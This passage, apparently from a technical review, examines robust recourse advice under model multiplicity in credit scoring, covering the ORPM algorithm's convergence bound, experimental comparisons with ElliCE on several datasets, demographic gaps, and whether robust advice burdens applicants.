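Jiang, Rago and colleagues (2025), in *Argumentative Ensembling for Robust Recourse under Model Multiplicity*, compared four definitions of an acceptable group and proved that they reduce to two. The stricter one is equivalent to the 2023 method. The looser one can return recommendations that no model supports, though this almost never happened in their experiments. They tested eight versions of the method on three datasets against the two extensions of majority voting. They report that the method had the properties they wanted and accounted for preferences without compromising task performance.

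### ORPM: more weight for the models that reject

*Optimizing Recourse Under Predictive Multiplicity* looks for one affordable change that satisfies every model on a list. The models can be of different types. Let h₁, …, hₙ be the models, x₀ the original application, c(x₀, x) the cost of changing it to x, and δ the applicant's budget. The loss ℓ(hᵢ(x), 1) falls as model i's score for approval rises. The task is to find

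min over x with c(x₀, x) ≤ δ of max over i of ℓ(hᵢ(x), 1),

which amounts to making the lowest of the n scores as high as the budget allows.

Jabbari's algorithm, ORPM, starts with equal weights for all the models and repeats these steps:

1. Find the affordable change xₜ with the lowest weighted average loss.
2. Calculate each model's loss vₜ,ᵢ for that change.
3. Multiply each model's weight wₜ,ᵢ by exp(η vₜ,ᵢ), where η is a small learning rate, and rescale the weights so that they sum to 1.

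A model that gives the change a low score gains weight, so the next change has to score higher on that model. With η = 0.025, one round multiplies a model's weight by 1.020 if its loss is 0.8 and by 1.003 if its loss is 0.1.

Jabbari proves a limit on how far the result is from optimal. Imagine that the lender picks one of the T recommended changes at random. The gap is the highest average loss this causes for any model, minus the lowest loss that a single affordable change could achieve against the average weights. If no loss exceeds B, the right choice of η ensures that

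gap ≤ 2B √(ln n / T) + the average error of the solver in step 1.

With 10 models, B = 1 and an exact solver, a gap of at most 0.05 requires 2√(ln 10 / T) ≤ 0.05, so T must be at least 4 × 2.3026 / 0.0025, or 3,685 rounds. A hundred models would need twice as many, because the required number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the number of models. The proof gives a tighter bound, with a factor of 9/8 instead of 2, which reduces the requirement for 10 models to 1,166 rounds.

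The gap can be small even when no single recommendation is good. Suppose the bank considers only Rules A and B, and the applicant's budget is 0.30. Within that budget, one change satisfies A and another satisfies B, but no change satisfies both. Choosing between the two at random satisfies each rule half the time, and the gap is zero. But whichever recommendation the applicant receives will fail one of the rules.

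This problem does not arise when the losses are convex, as logistic loss is for linear models, because the average of the recommended changes then meets the same bound. For neural networks, ORPM uses a solver that may stop at a local optimum, so the theorem's guarantee does not apply. For decision trees, the solver outputs how far its solution could be from the optimum, and ORPM returns the single best change it has found.

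Jabbari's experiments usually ran for 200 rounds. With 24 models and B = 1, the bound at that point is about 0.25, which is a weak guarantee. In practice, the share of people with valid advice settled much sooner. Excluding the Give Me Some Credit dataset, it was the same after 100 rounds as after 1,000 in 129 of 135 configurations.

### ORPM on known and new models

Jabbari tested the method on a synthetic dataset and five real ones: COMPAS, German Credit, Give Me Some Credit, Polish company bankruptcies and Californian incomes. Each list contained 6, 12 or 24 models, which were all linear, all neural networks or a mixture. Many models used only some of the features. A model qualified if its accuracy was at most five percentage points below that of a central logistic regression. This standard allows more disagreement than retraining with a new seed usually produces.

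The tests compared ORPM with ROAR, ElliCE, a method that directly tries to reduce the largest loss, and ordinary recourse for one model on the list. ORPM satisfied all the listed models most often on every dataset except Give Me Some Credit, where other methods did better for lists of neural models and for mixed lists.

In these comparisons, ORPM had to satisfy the listed models, whereas ElliCE is designed to satisfy every model in an ellipsoid. Jabbari therefore also tested the advice on 50 new linear models drawn from that ellipsoid. The table gives the percentage of people whose advice satisfied every model in the group. Budgets are in standard deviations.

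| Dataset | Budget | ORPM, 24 listed | ElliCE, 24 listed | ORPM, 50 new | ElliCE, 50 new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 5 | 94.0 | 76.5 | 72.5 | 89.5 |
| Polish bankruptcies | 5 | 97.0 | 73.5 | 96.0 | 74.0 |
| German Credit | 5 | 100 | 25.5 | 99.0 | 27.0 |
| Give Me Some Credit | 50 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 99.0 |
| Californian incomes | 3 | 74.0 | 60.0 | 65.0 | 58.5 |

On the Give Me Some Credit dataset, ORPM found recourse that satisfied all 24 listed models for every person, but none of it satisfied all 50 new models. A single new model that rejected everyone could cause this, but a lender that had checked only the listed models would have had no warning. The budget was also unrealistic, since nobody can change their finances by 50 standard deviations.

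ElliCE has the opposite weakness because it guards against models that may never appear. On German Credit, this probably used up the budget before the worst-case score reached the threshold.

In Jabbari's experiment with neural networks, the smallest change that satisfied 12 networks almost never satisfied 50 new ones. ORPM instead uses the budget to raise the lowest score as far as possible. This moves the applicant away from the decision boundaries, which the experiment suggests helps advice transfer to new networks.

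| Dataset | Budget | ORPM, 12 listed (%) | ORPM, 50 new (%) | Smallest change, 50 new (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 3 | 92 | 90 | 0 |
| Polish bankruptcies | 3 | 94 | 88 | 0 |
| German Credit | 3 | 94 | 20 | 0 |
| Give Me Some Credit | 75 | 92 | 92 | 0 |
| Californian incomes | 7.5 | 100 | 100 | 2 |

The extra distance evidently matters more than the number of models on the list. Stable-neighbour search also made recourse far more stable by moving people farther from the boundary. German Credit is the exception, with 94% success on the listed networks and 20% on the new ones. The dataset has 67 encoded features and only 600 records after balancing, so equally accurate networks can differ more.

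### Budget and disagreement between models

Success tended to be low at small budgets, then rose sharply and levelled off as the budget grew. With five decision trees on COMPAS, Jabbari found a change that satisfied all five for 25.0% of people at a budget of 0.5, 62.5% at 2, 76.5% at 5 and 78.5% at 10. The best competing method reached 46.0% at a budget of 2. With 12 trees on the income data, the success rate was 43.5% at budgets of both 5 and 10.

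Longer and more varied lists of models generally made success less likely. Lists that combined linear models with neural networks were harder to satisfy than lists of only one type, and the difference was largest on the Give Me Some Credit dataset.

Two experiments on German Credit, both with a budget of 2, show that advice can fail for different reasons. With 24 linear models, 57.2% of people had a single change within the budget that satisfied every model, and most of the others had at least one model they could not satisfy within the budget. With 12 decision trees, people could satisfy a given tree within the budget in 99.5% of cases on average, and could satisfy every tree separately in 94.5%, but a single change satisfied all the trees in only 53.4%. Most of the failures with trees therefore occurred because the trees required different changes, as the three rules do in the loan example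 with a budget of 0.32.

ORPM reached 57.1% and 53.4% in the two cases, close to the best possible results, so a better algorithm would hardly help. With a budget of 5, a change that satisfied all 12 trees existed for everyone, and ORPM found one for 98.4% of people.

### Differences between demographic groups

Requiring one change to satisfy every model can affect some groups more than others. Jabbari compared people under 40 with older people on the Give Me Some Credit dataset, using 12 decision trees and a budget of 1. On average across the trees, the share of people with a change within this budget was 6.7 percentage points lower in the younger group. The difference grew to 26.9 points when people needed a change within budget for every tree, and to 29.5 points when the same change had to satisfy all the trees. The difference was 16.4 points with six trees and 33.5 points with 24.

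ORPM's success rates showed the same difference as the best possible rates, so the search algorithm did not cause the difference. Most of the increase came from younger applicants who could not satisfy at least one of the trees within the budget.

A larger budget did not reliably reduce the differences between groups. With 24 linear models, raising it from 5 to 10 cut the age difference on Give Me Some Credit from 36.7 to 19.6 points. On COMPAS, raising it from 1 to 2 increased the difference between men and women from 7.0 to 16.5 points. Many of the confidence intervals are wide, so the individual figures are uncertain. A difference can also be small because few people in any group have valid advice. For neural networks on Give Me Some Credit, the difference was zero when only 10% of each group had valid advice.

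### Which models a guarantee covers

A lender that tells an applicant "this change will work" needs to know which models the statement covers. ElliCE's guarantee covers every model in the ellipsoid, including models nobody has trained, but not good models outside it.

A list gives a narrower guarantee, covering only the models on it, but the lender can check it directly. Once ORPM has found a change, the lender can run every listed model on it and see whether they all approve. This check is conclusive even when the convergence theorem does not apply. Argumentative ensembling guarantees validity only for the models it selects, so the lender has to keep using those models for the guarantee to hold.

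None of the three methods guarantees approval by a future model. Turbal and colleagues tested one kind of future change by splitting each dataset in half, generating advice with models trained on one half, and checking it against models trained on the other. ElliCE did at least as well as the other methods. However, both halves came from the same dataset, and a lender's future data may come from different economic conditions.

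A lender could make a limited statistical claim about whether a recommended change will still lead to approval after retraining. Suppose it chooses the change, then trains 50 new models with random seeds, and all of them approve the applicant who makes it. The lender can then be 95% confident that the next model from the same pipeline and data has a less than 5.8% chance of rejecting that applicant, because 0.942⁵⁰ is about 0.05. The claim is invalid if the lender tries many changes on the same 50 models until one passes, and it does not cover models trained on new data.

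### Whether robust advice asks too much

An objection to robust advice is that it makes applicants meet the requirements of models the bank may never use. If the bank uses Rule B, the applicant needs only 0.15 more in savings, but the advice that satisfies all three rules also requires 0.30 more in income, which Rule B does not use.

Theory partly supports the objection. Turbal and colleagues prove that a larger tolerance requires a longer change, except in special cases such as when the advice leads to the point where every feature is 0. On FICO, the changes that satisfied the perturbed networks were 43% longer than those that satisfied the retrained ones. Jabbari notes that a finite list of models may not require a longer change, because every model on it may already accept the shortest one.

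The robust change is worth the extra effort only if the model is likely enough to change. Suppose the bank uses Rule A and may switch to Rule B. An applicant who raises income by 0.30 and is then rejected under Rule B has to raise savings by 0.15, for a total of 0.45. The robust change takes one step of 0.335. Counting only distance, it is the better choice if the chance of a switch is above 24%. If the bank uses Rule B and may switch to Rule A, the threshold is 62%, because the smallest change that satisfies Rule B is so short. A second rejection also takes up the applicant's time, and including that would lower both thresholds.

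Robust advice may also make applicants more likely to repay, which the objection overlooks. In the loan example, people repay exactly when income and savings sum to at least 0. An applicant who makes the smallest change that satisfies Rule A ends up with a sum of −0.15, gets the loan and defaults. The change that satisfies all three rules brings the sum to 0, and the applicant repays. Real lenders do not know the true rule, and a recommended change may not affect repayment at all. But advice that works under only one of many good models is more likely to work because of that model's mistakes.

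The strongest part of the objection is that the lender benefits from being free to replace its model, while robust advice places the burden of that freedom on the applicant. A lender that will not promise to judge returning applicants with the model used to advise them could tell each applicant both the easiest change that would satisfy the current model and the robust change, and say until what date the current model will stay in use. An applicant who can raise savings within a week would reasonably choose the easier change.
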